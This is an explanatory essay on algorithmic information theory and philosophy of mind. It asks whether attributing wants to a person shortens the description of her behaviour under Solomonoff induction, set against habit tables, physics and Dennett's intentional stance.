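Someone who can pick a new goal after each move can explain every move. "She wanted to be by the window" accounts for a step towards the window, and "she wanted to be by the door" accounts for a step towards the door. The log loss falls to zero, but the program now has to include the goals. Accounting for any of four possible moves takes at least four goals, and naming one of four goals takes 2 bits, the same as naming the move. This method therefore saves no bits at any step, and because the program also includes the definition of "want", its total always stays about 300 bits above the total for guessing.

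A longer list of goals doesn't help. With 1,024 goals, each takes 10 bits to name, but if the goals are spread evenly over the four moves, 256 of them imply any given move. The corresponding versions of the program fit that move equally well, and their weights add up to 256 × 2^(−10) = 2^(−2), which is equivalent to 2 bits again.

Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of astronomers adding epicycles to the Earth-centred model of the planets, which made the model fit the observations better but also made it more complex.

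A goal therefore saves bits only if it lasts. Naming a goal takes 10 bits, so it has to guide her for 7 steps before it saves anything, and the program also has to mark when the goal changes. The simplest way is to flag at every step whether it has changed. If goals last 20 steps on average, the flags add about 0.29 bits a step and naming the new goals adds another 0.5, which roughly halves the saving, from 1.63 bits a step to 0.85. With this code, goals that last fewer than nine steps on average save nothing. Wants that change often can still be worth including if the changes follow a rule, because "coffee in the morning, the train in the evening" takes far fewer bits than naming the goal again twice a day.

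### Which programs use the concept?

The Solomonoff prior assigns weights to whole programs, with no separate weight for a concept. Ray Solomonoff thought of a concept as a "macro", a string of instructions that a program can contain. On this view, the weight of "want" has to mean the total weight of all the programs that use it.

A Solomonoff-style prior adds up the weights of all programs that make the same predictions, so their total can be much larger than the weight of the shortest one. If 1,024 versions of the 310-bit "want" program differed only in details that never affected a prediction, together they would weigh as much as one 300-bit program and would break even 6 steps sooner. The rival programs also have variants, so this needn't favour "want".

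Adding up the weights is straightforward when the hypothesis concerns what the data will look like. Rathmanner and Hutter do this for "all ravens are black", which is true in many possible worlds and so doesn't give the data a single probability. They add the prior weights of all the worlds in which the proportion of non-black ravens is zero. "Uses the concept of wanting" is different because it concerns how a program arrives at its predictions. In one room, a habit table can give the same predictions as a program that works out the way to X, and a physical simulation of her brain might too. Adding the weights of every program that predicts like a goal-seeker would therefore include these rival programs.

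We would have to classify programs by their inner workings instead, and computer scientists disagree about how to do that. Quicksort and mergesort both sort lists, but they are different algorithms. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that algorithms can't be defined as classes of equivalent programs, because no suitable equivalence relation exists. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* defines them this way, but concedes that whether two programs are essentially the same is subjective. Even the coarser question of whether two programs compute the same function is undecidable.

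It is hard to tell whether a program uses the concept "want". A programmer could speed up a program that works out how to reach X by storing a few answers in advance, then a few more, until only a lookup table remained. No single change would seem large enough to remove the concept, yet the final program is just a table of habits. A program could also contain a complete definition of "want" and never call it.

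Two papers offer partial solutions. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines an equivalence that captures "same algorithm" reasonably well, but only for simple programs whose inputs and outputs have fixed lengths. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with Blass and colleagues' paper, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance between programs. Someone could then ask how far a program is from a textbook planner, but they would still have to choose a cut-off.

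The log-odds rule avoids these problems when it compares two programs that someone has written down. The arithmetic in the worked example is therefore sound, and the weight of any program that plainly uses "want" is a lower bound on the weight of the concept. But an exact posterior probability for "people have wants" lacks a clear meaning. This hardly matters for prediction. As Grace Solomonoff notes, if two programs always produce the same output, how they produce it makes no difference to any probability, apart from the time they take.

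### If the starting language has no word for "want"

A predictor that starts with a minimal language and a fixed list of hypotheses might never use "want". The Solomonoff mixture includes the concept from the start, because it contains every program, and some programs build "want" from scratch. The mixture's log loss can exceed any program's by at most that program's length. It therefore exceeds the "want" program's loss by at most 310 bits, plus the few bits of the guessing program that "want" was added to, whether the data cover a day of her moves or fifty years. The mixture can also use a goal that wasn't specified in advance, because it contains all 1,024 versions of the program, one for each goal, and her moves soon single out the right one.

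The 310-bit figure is only an upper limit, because "want" may have a much shorter definition that nobody has thought of. If so, the mixture already benefits from it, and the bound is tighter. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this point for sequences in general.

The guarantee is weak for short records. After 100 steps, guessing has lost 200 bits, while the bound guarantees only that the mixture has lost less than 310 + 37 = 347 bits. The bound doesn't drop below the loss from guessing until the break-even point of 190 steps. It also doesn't show which programs the mixture relies on. In a single room, the 48-bit habit table would account for most of the mixture's success, and "want" would contribute almost nothing.

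*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) compares two guarantees of this kind for a close relative of Solomonoff's predictor. The first applies to every possible sequence of data and limits how far the predictor can fall behind a particular rival. That limit depends on how much information the rival contains. The second covers all rivals at once, even incomputable ones, but its limit depends on the complexity of the process that generated the data. For human behaviour, that process includes a brain and everything that acts on it, so the limit could be enormous. The first guarantee is more useful here because it requires only that the "want" program be short and predict well, and it holds even if nothing in people's heads corresponds to a want.

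Both guarantees hold for ideal predictors that no computer can run, but they may not hold for a close approximation. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can be as close as we like to the mixture on average and still make errors whose total grows exponentially with the complexity of the environment. The proof uses histories to which the mixture assigns extremely low probability but which one particular environment is certain to produce. If the approximation predicts by tossing a coin after such histories, its average performance barely changes, because the average gives them almost no weight. In the environment that produces them, however, it may go on tossing coins for a very long time. If a person's behaviour takes 310 bits to describe, their early steps could be such a history. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, and it doesn't show that predictors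 trained on real data behave this way.

A prior that favours "want" from the beginning can help early on, but it makes little difference over a long run. According to *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, no other reasonable prior gives essentially better bounds than the Solomonoff prior, where "reasonable" means that a short program can compute it. Building in "want" can improve on the Solomonoff prior by at most roughly the number of bits it takes to describe what was built in, which is about 300 in the example. That is 1.6 bits a step over the first 190 steps, nearly the whole benefit of having the concept, but 0.0003 bits a step over a million steps.

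## Does the answer depend on the starting language?

In the worked example, "want" took 300 bits because the starting language had no word for it. A programmer could instead start with a language in which "want" is a basic instruction with a 5-bit code. Adding 10 bits for the woman's goal makes the "want" program 15 bits long, and it breaks even with guessing after about 9 steps instead of 190. In a single room, the odds change from 2²⁶² to 1 in favour of a 48-bit habit table to 2³³ to 1 in favour of "want". Watching her in that room for longer won't help decide between the two programs, because both predict her equally well there.

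### The length of a translator

The invariance theorem limits how far two languages can disagree. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found it independently in the 1960s. For any two universal reference machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

To prove it, write a program t that makes U imitate V. This is possible because U is universal. U reads t and then treats whatever follows as a program for V. If p is the shortest program that makes V output x, then t followed by p makes U output x, so

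K_U(x) ≤ |t| + K_V(x).

A translator in the other direction gives the same inequality with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer translator. Neither translator depends on x, so the same c holds for a ten-bit string and for a record of a whole life. Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, whose shortest programs for any string differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits.

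That number can depend on details that seem trivial. A standard way to build a universal machine is to number all the machines and put the imitated machine's number in front of its program. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, write the number n as n zeros followed by a one, so imitating machine number 1,000,000 takes 1,000,001 extra bits. Bédard writes the number in binary, with a marker for its length, so imitating the same machine takes only 39 extra bits.

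The theorem also applies to prediction. As with the earlier bound on the mixture's log loss, the total log loss of a predictor that starts without "want" is never more than |t| bits higher than that of a predictor with "want" built in.

### How large the constant can be

Each pair of languages has its own constant, and no single constant works for all pairs. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to make any string look simple. If a long program outputs the string on one universal machine, we can build a second machine that is identical except that one very short program makes it run the long one.

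The same trick can make a simple thing look complicated. Wei Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, an online list of puzzles, asks whether complexity is objective. One commenter points out that a language could have a gigabyte-long code for NAND, a basic operation from which all of logic can be built. If the definition of "want" had to include that code once, it would grow by eight billion bits. At one step a second, we would have to watch the woman for about 155 years before using the definition took no more bits than guessing.

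Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we choose two machines and then collect more and more data, the difference in complexity per symbol between them shrinks to zero. But if we already have the data when we choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. The second case applies when we ask whether "want" is worth including in a description of one particular record.

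Kolmogorov, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, answered that complexities measured on reasonable machines should differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is almost uniquely defined. A few hundred bits is a small difference for a novel that takes millions of bits to describe, but it is the entire length of the definition of "want" in the worked example.

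A commenter under Wei Dai's list guesses more cautiously that a simple-looking Turing machine is within a few thousand bits of the "right" one, though it is unclear what "right" means. If the "want" program were 3,000 bits longer, it would take about 2,030 steps to break even against guessing, or 34 minutes at one step a second. The delay is more serious against habit tables, where "want" would become the shorter description only from the sixty-ninth room on, instead of the seventh. For an observer who had seen her in a dozen rooms, the answer would still depend on the language.

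### Concepts that a language cannot express

The theorem only covers universal languages. If one language can't run the other's programs, there may be no translator at all.

*LT^2C^2* (Romano, Sigman and Figueira, 2013) presents a language that is deliberately not universal. It uses operations that people perform in their heads, such as printing and repeating symbols, and it can describe every finite binary string, but it is too weak to detect patterns that people can't see, such as the binary digits of π. A language like this can always record someone's movements one by one, but it may be unable to state the rule "take the best route to the coffee machine". It would then have no definition of "want", not even a long one, and more data wouldn't help.

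Any universal language can define "want" if some program can recognise wants. Describing what a person wants may be harder. Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language can't define truth for its own sentences. Wei Dai applies this to a prior that weights hypotheses by the length of their descriptions in such a language. Suppose an alien claims to have a device that correctly judges every sentence of the language. The device has no finite description in that language, so the prior gives the claim zero probability, although a person would give it a small positive probability. If the woman wanted this device instead of coffee, the language couldn't define her goal.

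We might therefore require a language that can describe everything people's preferences refer to, and nothing more. This standard is hard to check, because for any language there is a stronger one that can define more things. Still, the weaker language can describe a class that includes the device, such as devices that have answered every test question correctly. This is probably enough for forecasting, since the woman can only check finitely many answers herself.

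Commenters under Wei Dai's list defend ordinary Solomonoff induction in a similar way. Suppose the aliens' device reports which programs will stop, which no computer can work out in general. A predictor can still use the computable rule of trusting the device whenever it reports that a program will run forever. The predictor then gets much of the device's benefit without describing how it works.

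### Grue

Even when two languages can express the same things, their basic terms determine which hypotheses are short. The standard example is "grue", a word invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. For some chosen future date, a thing is grue if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date.

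"All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "All emeralds are grue" because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise".

"Want" has a similar rival. Say that a person "wunts" coffee if she heads towards it until noon tomorrow and away from it afterwards. If "want" is basic, a program that uses "wunt" needs perhaps 20 extra bits to specify the time. If "wunt" and its reverse are basic, the program that uses "want" needs those extra bits. The two programs make the same predictions until noon, so no observation before then can change the odds between them. If these are the only programs considered, a forecaster using the first language gives odds of about a million to one that she will keep seeking coffee after noon, while a forecaster using the second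 gives the same odds that she will start avoiding it.

If she keeps heading for the coffee after noon, the "wunt" program loses about 5.4 bits more per step than the "want" program, so its 20-bit lead is gone in four steps. The invariance theorem guarantees this kind of recovery, but it comes too late for someone who must decide before noon whether to make her a coffee for the afternoon.

### Mathematics, psychology and human language

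Real languages also have biases. One of Wei Dai's commenters suggests that English favours hypotheses about minds, Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells, and another language would favour continuous mathematics. Such biases matter for Yudkowsky's claim that Maxwell's equations are a simpler explanation of lightning than Thor.

Another commenter made much the same argument about physics and God. An opponent replied that nobody can look inside the universal prior to see whether it favours mathematics over psychology, and that hypotheses about agency have also been very effective throughout human history. The commenter answered that anyone can check how short mathematical theories are by writing them in first-order logic. The opponent agreed, but thought this would mainly matter if we met aliens who could follow our mathematical notation and not our English.

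Neither argument settles which language to start from. Anyone can count the symbols of a theory in first-order logic, but the count supports physics only if logic is the right language for measuring simplicity. The past success of hypotheses about agency is good evidence for them, but log loss already measures that success. Giving "want" a shorter code because it has predicted well, and then using the same predictions as data, counts the evidence twice.

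Commenters also looked for a neutral language. One idea is to admit only languages with short translators into one another, but there are infinitely many groups of such languages, and choosing a group is as arbitrary as choosing a language. Another idea is to average over all universal machines, but there are infinitely many, so someone would first have to decide how to weight them.

Armstrong, in *Human priors, features and models, languages, and Solmonoff induction*, proposes using human concepts as the starting language. People quickly recall the distinctions they often need, much as an efficient code gives frequent symbols short codewords. A kitchen worker has to distinguish boning knives from filleting knives, while most other people can think of both as kitchen knives. If we treat a person's concepts as a programming language, familiar situations have short descriptions and therefore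 high prior probabilities. "Want" would have a very short description, since nearly everyone uses it every day.

Armstrong restricts this advantage to social life. Evolution gave people social concepts because they help in dealing with other people, and that is no reason to trust them about lightning. Someone who understood this would conclude that Maxwell's equations are a simpler explanation of lightning than Thor. On this view, "want" can have a short code in a theory of where the woman will walk, but not in a theory of storms. The short code reflects bits that the concept saved for our ancestors, and we can count those savings as long as we don't count the same evidence again later.

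Romano and colleagues turned a small part of human thought into an exact language and tested it. They asked people who understood randomness well to produce random binary sequences. In this language, the human sequences were less complex than sequences from a computer's pseudorandom number generator, and they became simpler as the participants tired. A version of the language fitted to one person's earlier sequences predicted that person's later ones better than an average version did, which suggests that the best language for describing people may vary from person to person. The language covers only binary sequences and has nothing like a goal in it, so we can't use the study to determine how short the code for "want" should be.

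Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, explains why we can't simply choose the language that best matches reality, whose basic terms would correspond to the real divisions in the world. We don't know that language, and finding it is one of the main purposes of inductive reasoning. If rational people had to begin with it, they would have to finish much of science before starting. For example, scientific revolutions often introduce a new language in which the world is simpler to describe. In the old language, the new theory may be so long that its prior probability is unfairly low, or it may be impossible to express.

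Pruss still thinks some languages are unacceptable, such as one that can describe only fairies briefly. He proposes a language that suits human beings as communicators. He admits that this choice is centred on humans, but gives two reasons to expect it to lead to the truth: human nature may require us to trust it to some extent, and a good God who loves the truth may have created us. Readers who accept neither need some other reason to expect this. Ordinary English also has a short word for fairies, so fitting a language to human communication does little to separate useful concepts like "want" from useless ones.

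### Can more data make the choice irrelevant?

Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that the starting language stops mattering in the long run. If some computable random process generates the data, then with probability 1 every version of the Solomonoff predictor converges to the true probabilities, so forecasters who started with different languages would end up making the same predictions. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

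The larger difficulty is that nobody can run any of these predictors. In 1963 Hilary Putnam argued that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by running the predictor before each bit and then choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor's log loss is at least one bit at every step. Similarly, a woman who could read a forecaster's predictions and always turned the other way would be following a simple rule that this forecaster could never learn.

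Putnam's argument doesn't apply to the Solomonoff prior because the prior isn't computable. It is semi-computable, which means that a program can approach each of its probabilities from below, with estimates that never get worse. Sterkenburg uses a second diagonal argument to show that its *predictions* lack even this property. If a program could approach them from below, we could use it to build a sequence. We would write 1s until the program confirmed that the predictor gives the next 1 a probability above one half, which must happen eventually because the predictor can learn an endless run of 1s. Then we would write a 0, return to writing 1s, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable and contain infinitely many 0s, each at a point where the predictor gave 1 the higher probability. The predictor would never converge on this sequence, but it is supposed to converge on every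 computable one, so no such program can exist.

Leike and Hutter first proved this result in 2015, and Sterkenburg's proof is simpler. A program can still produce estimates that eventually settle on the right prediction, but nobody can be sure that the next estimate is better than the last. Counting all predictors of this weaker kind as legitimate doesn't help, because Putnam's argument then applies to this wider class. Anyone who uses the estimates must also decide when to stop updating them. If they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's original argument applies to it.

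According to Sterkenburg, Neth argued in 2023 that this creates a dilemma. Critics complain that the prior depends on a language, and defenders answer that all versions converge. Critics also complain that nobody can compute the prior, and defenders answer that we can use computable approximations. Defenders can't give both answers at once, because two computable approximations don't necessarily converge. Each has patterns it can't learn, and these may differ.

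The starting language could determine whether a computer with a limited search can use "want" at all. Suppose the computer can test a trillion programs. If it tries them in order of length, it gets to programs about 40 bits long. With "want" built into the language, it finds the 15-bit program and can use it from then on. Without it, the program is 310 bits long and the computer never reaches it, however much data it has. An ideal predictor could still use the longer program, though the extra length would be a disadvantage. A cleverer search might find "want" by building it up from shorter useful pieces, but the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee this.

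Ray Solomonoff thought the uncomputable prior could serve as a "gold standard" for real systems. He saw the approximations as tools that get closer to the ideal with more computing time. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor is an approximation of some version of the ideal, because we can design a universal machine and a time limit that make it one. We therefore can't use the standard to choose between an approximation that starts with "want" and one that starts with habits.

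The remaining option is to defend a particular machine. Rathmanner and Hutter, who support Solomonoff's theory, call the choice of machine an outstanding problem. They show that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme for the machines it imitates, and they think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

A theorem in Sterkenburg's chapter shows that any computable way of assigning positive weights to all the hypotheses in the mixture gives a prior that some universal machine also produces. Choosing a language in which "want" takes 300 bits is therefore much like directly giving it a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰. Sterkenburg concludes that arguments for a natural machine look a lot like arguments for particular assumptions about the world. If so, the case for giving "want" a short code has to rest partly on what people are like.

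## If physics predicts behaviour, what does "want" add?

So far we have compared "want" with guessing and with tables of habits. Comparing it with physics is a harder test. The woman is made of atoms, so a program given the laws of physics and the exact state of her body and surroundings could in principle compute every step she takes.

Call this program q, and let q′ be the same program with a K-bit definition of "want" added. Both compute the same atoms and give every event the same probability, so they have the same log loss and differ only in length. By the log-odds rule,

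w(q′ | x) / w(q | x) = 2^(−K).

If the definition takes 300 bits, the odds against q′ are about 10⁹⁰ to 1, and no amount of data can change them. A starting language that expresses "want" in fewer bits reduces these odds but doesn't reverse them. With a 5-bit code for "want", they are still 32 to 1 against q′.

The argument holds whether or not the laws of physics are deterministic. If they are, q gives a probability of 1 to whatever happens and loses no bits, so nothing can predict better. If the laws involve chance, q gives the true probabilities, and any other probabilities lose more bits on average. An observer who also has to predict the weather and the coffee machine needs the laws anyway, so we can't count their length as part of what it takes to predict her behaviour.

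She could still have wants. Someone could run q, apply the definition to the simulated woman and find that she wants coffee, just as they could apply a definition of "whirlpool" to simulated water. The prior penalises q′ for containing text that doesn't help it predict, whether or not the definition is true of anything. But the case for "want" has been that it helps predict behaviour, and it doesn't seem to help here.

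### Removing theoretical terms

Philosophers of science once had a similar worry about atoms and fields. In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) asks why scientists who want to connect observations with each other should bring in unobservable things. He begins with the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks in it. This rule covers only two materials and one liquid, and it has exceptions, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron sphere can float. If we define specific gravity as weight divided by volume, a single law covers every solid and every liquid, namely that a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. "Want" has a similar advantage over a habit table, because it also covers new rooms.

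The dilemma is that if theoretical terms don't connect observations with each other, science has no use for them, and if they do, a law that mentions only observations could state the same connections directly. Science can therefore do without them either way. Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022) quotes Hempel's name for this conclusion, the "paradox of theorizing".

A theorem that the logician William Craig published in 1953 seems to show that such a replacement always exists. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, gives the proof and notes that the method could remove mental states from psychology. Take a psychological theory whose consequences a computer can list one by one, and keep only those that don't mention mental states. Call them F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on. This list can't serve as a set of axioms, because there may be no way to decide whether a given sentence is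 on it. A sentence that hasn't appeared yet might still turn up later. Craig's trick is to repeat each sentence according to its place on the list:

F(0), F(1) ∧ F(1), F(2) ∧ F(2) ∧ F(2), …

Repeating a sentence doesn't change what follows from it, but it makes the axioms recognisable. To check a sentence made of three copies of B, anyone can compute F(2) and see whether it is B. The new theory has the same observable consequences as the old one but no words for mental states.

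It is also unwieldy. Ketland points out that it has infinitely many axioms, depends on the original theory, and is complex even if that theory was simple. The philosopher Hartry Field complained that it doesn't explain anything in terms of a few basic principles. The method also needs a sharp line between observational and theoretical words, which is hard to draw. For example, "red" looks observational, but people also use it to describe blood cells too small to see.

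The obvious program for generating Craig's axioms takes more bits than the original theory. It stores that theory, including the definition of "want", and needs extra code to derive the consequences, throw out those that mention mental states, and copy each of the rest the right number of times. A shorter program that never uses "want" may exist, but Craig's theorem doesn't provide one.

The theorem also covers only what a theory strictly implies. Hempel himself objected that scientists reason inductively as well. If an observer sees the woman buy coffee beans, the theory that people have wants gives the observer more reason to expect her at the café tomorrow, but it doesn't imply that she will go. A theory that kept only the strict consequences could lose this connection between buying beans and going to the café.

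Craig's method would remove atoms along with wants. We usually keep atoms because a theory of atoms is far shorter than a list of everything it predicts, and the same reason could justify keeping "want". According to the redundancy argument, we no longer need wants once we have atoms. Whether that is true depends on what the physical program has to contain.

### The state of her brain

The argument assumed that q starts with the exact state of the woman's body. In the worked example, however, the data only record which square she is standing on, so the physical program needs another source for the state of her neurons.

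The physical program could store one bit for each synapse, or connection between neurons, in a person's brain. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so this would take 10¹⁴ bits, far fewer than an exact physical state would take. The stored bits could save at most the 0.37 bits a step that the "want" program still loses. Making up for the 10¹⁴ bits would therefore take at least about 2.7 × 10¹⁴ steps, or more than eight million years at one step a second.

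Another option is to simulate the whole universe from a simple beginning and then specify where and when the woman appears. Picking out one cubic metre and one second from the observable universe and its history takes roughly 330 bits, only slightly more than the 310-bit "want" program. But this works only if the simulation puts her at that place and time. If the laws involve chance, almost every run would produce a history without her, so the program would have to store the outcomes of an enormous number of chance events to get the right one.

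The defender of physics does best by averaging over her possible brain states. The program gives each state a prior probability, runs the physics from all of them, and drops those that would have made her move differently than she did. It then loses bits only for what her movements reveal about her brain, though describing a reasonable prior also takes bits. With a good enough prior, it would predict her at least as well on average as the "want" program does, without defining "want".

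The coarseness of the data suggests what "want" is for, though it doesn't by itself refute the redundancy argument. Most brain states that fit her record so far probably have her continuing towards the coffee machine, and "she wants coffee" may be the shortest way to say what those states have in common. An unlimited predictor wouldn't need this summary, because it could work through the states one by one.

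### Predictors with limited time

The Solomonoff prior charges nothing for computing time, but a speed prior does. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first one in 2002. In a simple version, a program that runs for t steps has the weight

2^(−|p|) / t,

so doubling its running time costs as much as adding one bit to its length.

This is a mild penalty for a slow program. If simulating the woman's atoms takes 10³⁰ times as long as working out the best route to the coffee machine, the speed prior adds a one-time penalty of about 100 bits. For the penalty to offset the 310 bits of the "want" program, the simulation would have to take about 2 × 10⁹³ times as long.

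Averaging over brain states is far slower than that. With 10¹⁴ synapses and one bit for each, there are 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ states to try. Running all of them multiplies the computing time by that number, which adds a penalty of 10¹⁴ bits under the speed prior. Unless there is a shortcut, the physical program therefore incurs the same penalty whether it stores the unobserved brain state or averages over the possibilities.

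*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict time limit instead of a gradual penalty. Among programs that finish within the limit, it looks for the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss. The length of that program, called epiplexity, measures how much structure the observer can find in the data, and its expected log loss measures how random the data look to that observer. A physical simulation that takes too long is excluded, so a program that uses "want" only has to score better than other programs that finish in time, such as habit tables.

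Data can look random to an observer with limited time even if a simple process generated it. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Anyone with the seed can compute the string quickly, but cryptographers believe no fast program can predict a good generator's output without it. Finzi and colleagues prove that to a fast observer without the seed, the string is almost entirely random and has almost no structure. So the simplicity of physics doesn't guarantee that such an observer can find useful patterns in people's behaviour or anything else.

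They also tested this with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. All the rules are equally short and take equally long to run, but the models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving with more training, and they learned the most structure. The researchers estimated the amount of structure by adding up how far the loss at each point in training was above its final level. This method is rough, but a more rigorous one usually ranked datasets similarly.

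Another experiment with rule 54 comes closest to the contest between physics and "want". One model predicted the final row directly, while another could work through the rows in between. At low computing budgets, the direct model gave the shorter total description, and the amount of structure in that model at first increased with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step model gave the shorter one, and both the total description and the amount of structure dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues infer that the step-by-step model had probably found the short exact rule. They think the direct model had to learn a larger collection of facts about moving patterns, called gliders, and their collisions.

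This result supports the reply to the redundancy argument, because the higher-level description was better until the observer had the resources to run the exact simulation. But cellular automata have no goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a resource-limited observer of people should learn the concept "want".

Two other experiments tested what happens when part of the starting state is hidden, as the woman's brain is. In the first, the models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells without seeing some of the starting cells. The computation they needed for the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as we would expect if they were trying every combination of hidden values.

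The second experiment used random sequences of eight symbols in which each symbol depended on the one before. The models received only part of the table of probabilities and learned to estimate the rest from the sequence itself. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table, so it never made such estimates. Similarly, the woman's brain can produce her behaviour without inferring her goal, but an observer has to infer it from her earlier steps. A predictor may therefore need concepts that appear nowhere in the process it predicts.

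Finzi and colleagues accept that, for natural data, a direct simulation of physics might be a much shorter program than any model now in use. But they think it would need so much computation that no physical observer could run it.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett had argued decades earlier that we treat people as having beliefs and desires because physics is too hard to use. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes his account of three ways to predict a chess computer. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to the state of its circuits. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designers intended and predict its moves from its program. From the intentional stance, we assume that it is rational and ask what a good move would be, given the information it has. Someone playing against the computer can usually use only the intentional stance.

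In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. A Martian and a human listen to a woman on the telephone. Her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian reaches the same prediction by computing a vast number of physical interactions, and can't understand how the human did it so easily.

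Dennett thinks the Martians would still be missing something real. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders shares, but they don't see that countless other movements would also have placed the order and had the same effect on the market. A defender of the redundancy argument can answer that the Martians could compute those cases too, by running the physics from different starting states. Grouping the movements as "ordering shares" wouldn't save the Martians any bits in describing what actually happens, though it would save anyone else a great deal of time.

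*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes the comparison exact with John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. The starting grid and this rule are enough to predict every later grid perfectly. Players nevertheless talk about gliders, five-cell shapes that move diagonally across the grid, and about "eaters" that destroy them. Predictions about gliders are quick but fallible, because debris can break a glider.

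A large enough arrangement of gliders and eaters can work as a general-purpose computer. By one estimate, it would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. It could play chess against itself. To predict its next move from the rule of the Game of Life, an observer would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or around 10¹⁸ cell updates. An observer who treats the computer as a chess player only has to look for a good move.

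The redundancy argument applies fully to this chess player. The observer can see every cell, and the rule is short and never predicts wrongly, so "it wants to checkmate" adds bits to the description without saving any elsewhere. The concept's only benefit is that it reduces the computation needed for prediction. Dennett accepts that physical predictions are the most accurate, but says they usually take too much computation to be practical.

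### Patterns that compress

*Real Patterns* also proposes a test for whether a pattern is really there. A pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, even if nobody ever finds that description. Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in which black and white bars alternate, with some dots reversed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If each dot has a 1% chance of being reversed, encoding which dots are reversed takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730 bits, which leaves 170 bits for describing the bars. At 50%, describing the bars only makes the message longer.

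"Want" passes this test if it makes a record of someone's behaviour shorter than a plain list of her movements, as it did after 190 steps in the worked example. The redundancy argument is stricter, because it compares "want" with the best description available. By Dennett's standard, the woman's wants, her habits and her atoms can all be real patterns in the same record, even if a Solomonoff predictor would give nearly all the weight to one of them. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* connects this standard to Kolmogorov complexity and argues that human learning consists of extracting such patterns from sensory input.

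The standard also allows two people to find different patterns in the same data. One may use a simple pattern and tolerate many errors, while another uses a complicated pattern with fewer errors. Both can make money by betting on their predictions, and the first may make more if quick calculation lets him place more bets. According to Dennett, two accounts of someone's beliefs and desires could be equally reliable over the long run and still disagree about a crucial case, such as whether she will kill herself, and there would be no deeper fact that made one of them correct.

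### Objections to Dennett

Stich objects that real people aren't ideally rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he has strange beliefs about the value of a quarter. Dennett's theory also assigns people the desires they ought to have, so it can't account for a man who spends a hot holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection.

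The spider is a problem for Dennett but not for every definition of "want", because a utility function can give the spider a high score whether or not anyone ought to want it. The boy's arithmetic is harder, because the planner has to include human error. Dennett considered describing imperfect reasoners this way, but worried that setting an acceptable amount of error would be like a chess rule that permits a certain number of illegal moves.

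Stich would compare other people with ourselves instead of with an ideally rational agent. We find familiar mistakes easy to understand because we make them too. A human forecaster needs to add almost nothing to use this standard, since she already has a mind to compare others with. In a minimal language the standard would need a long definition, for the same reason that Lewis's Principle of Charity would.

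Stich also thinks beliefs and desires are internal states that cause behaviour, not just devices for calculation, so if brains turn out not to contain anything of the kind, nobody has beliefs or desires. Dennett had suggested that some apparent people might be puppets controlled by Martians, and conceded that such a discovery would upset our view of them. Stich asks why it should, if all that matters is that the intentional stance predicts what they do. A forecaster could ignore the difference between a person and a puppet as long as the signals from Mars continued, but the difference would matter a great deal if the transmitter failed.

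Jerry Fodor held a stronger kind of realism. As Dennett describes it, beliefs are real only if they are definite structures in the brain, something like sentences in an inner language, and noise partly hides these structures from outside observers. Dennett replies that very different processes can produce the same pattern. He made one set of bar pictures by adding noise to sharp bars and another by sharpening blurry ones, and "bars" is a good short description of both. If Fodor is right, the rule for recognising wants might be shorter, because a program could detect them directly in the brain. But adding that rule to a complete physical simulation would not improve its predictions.

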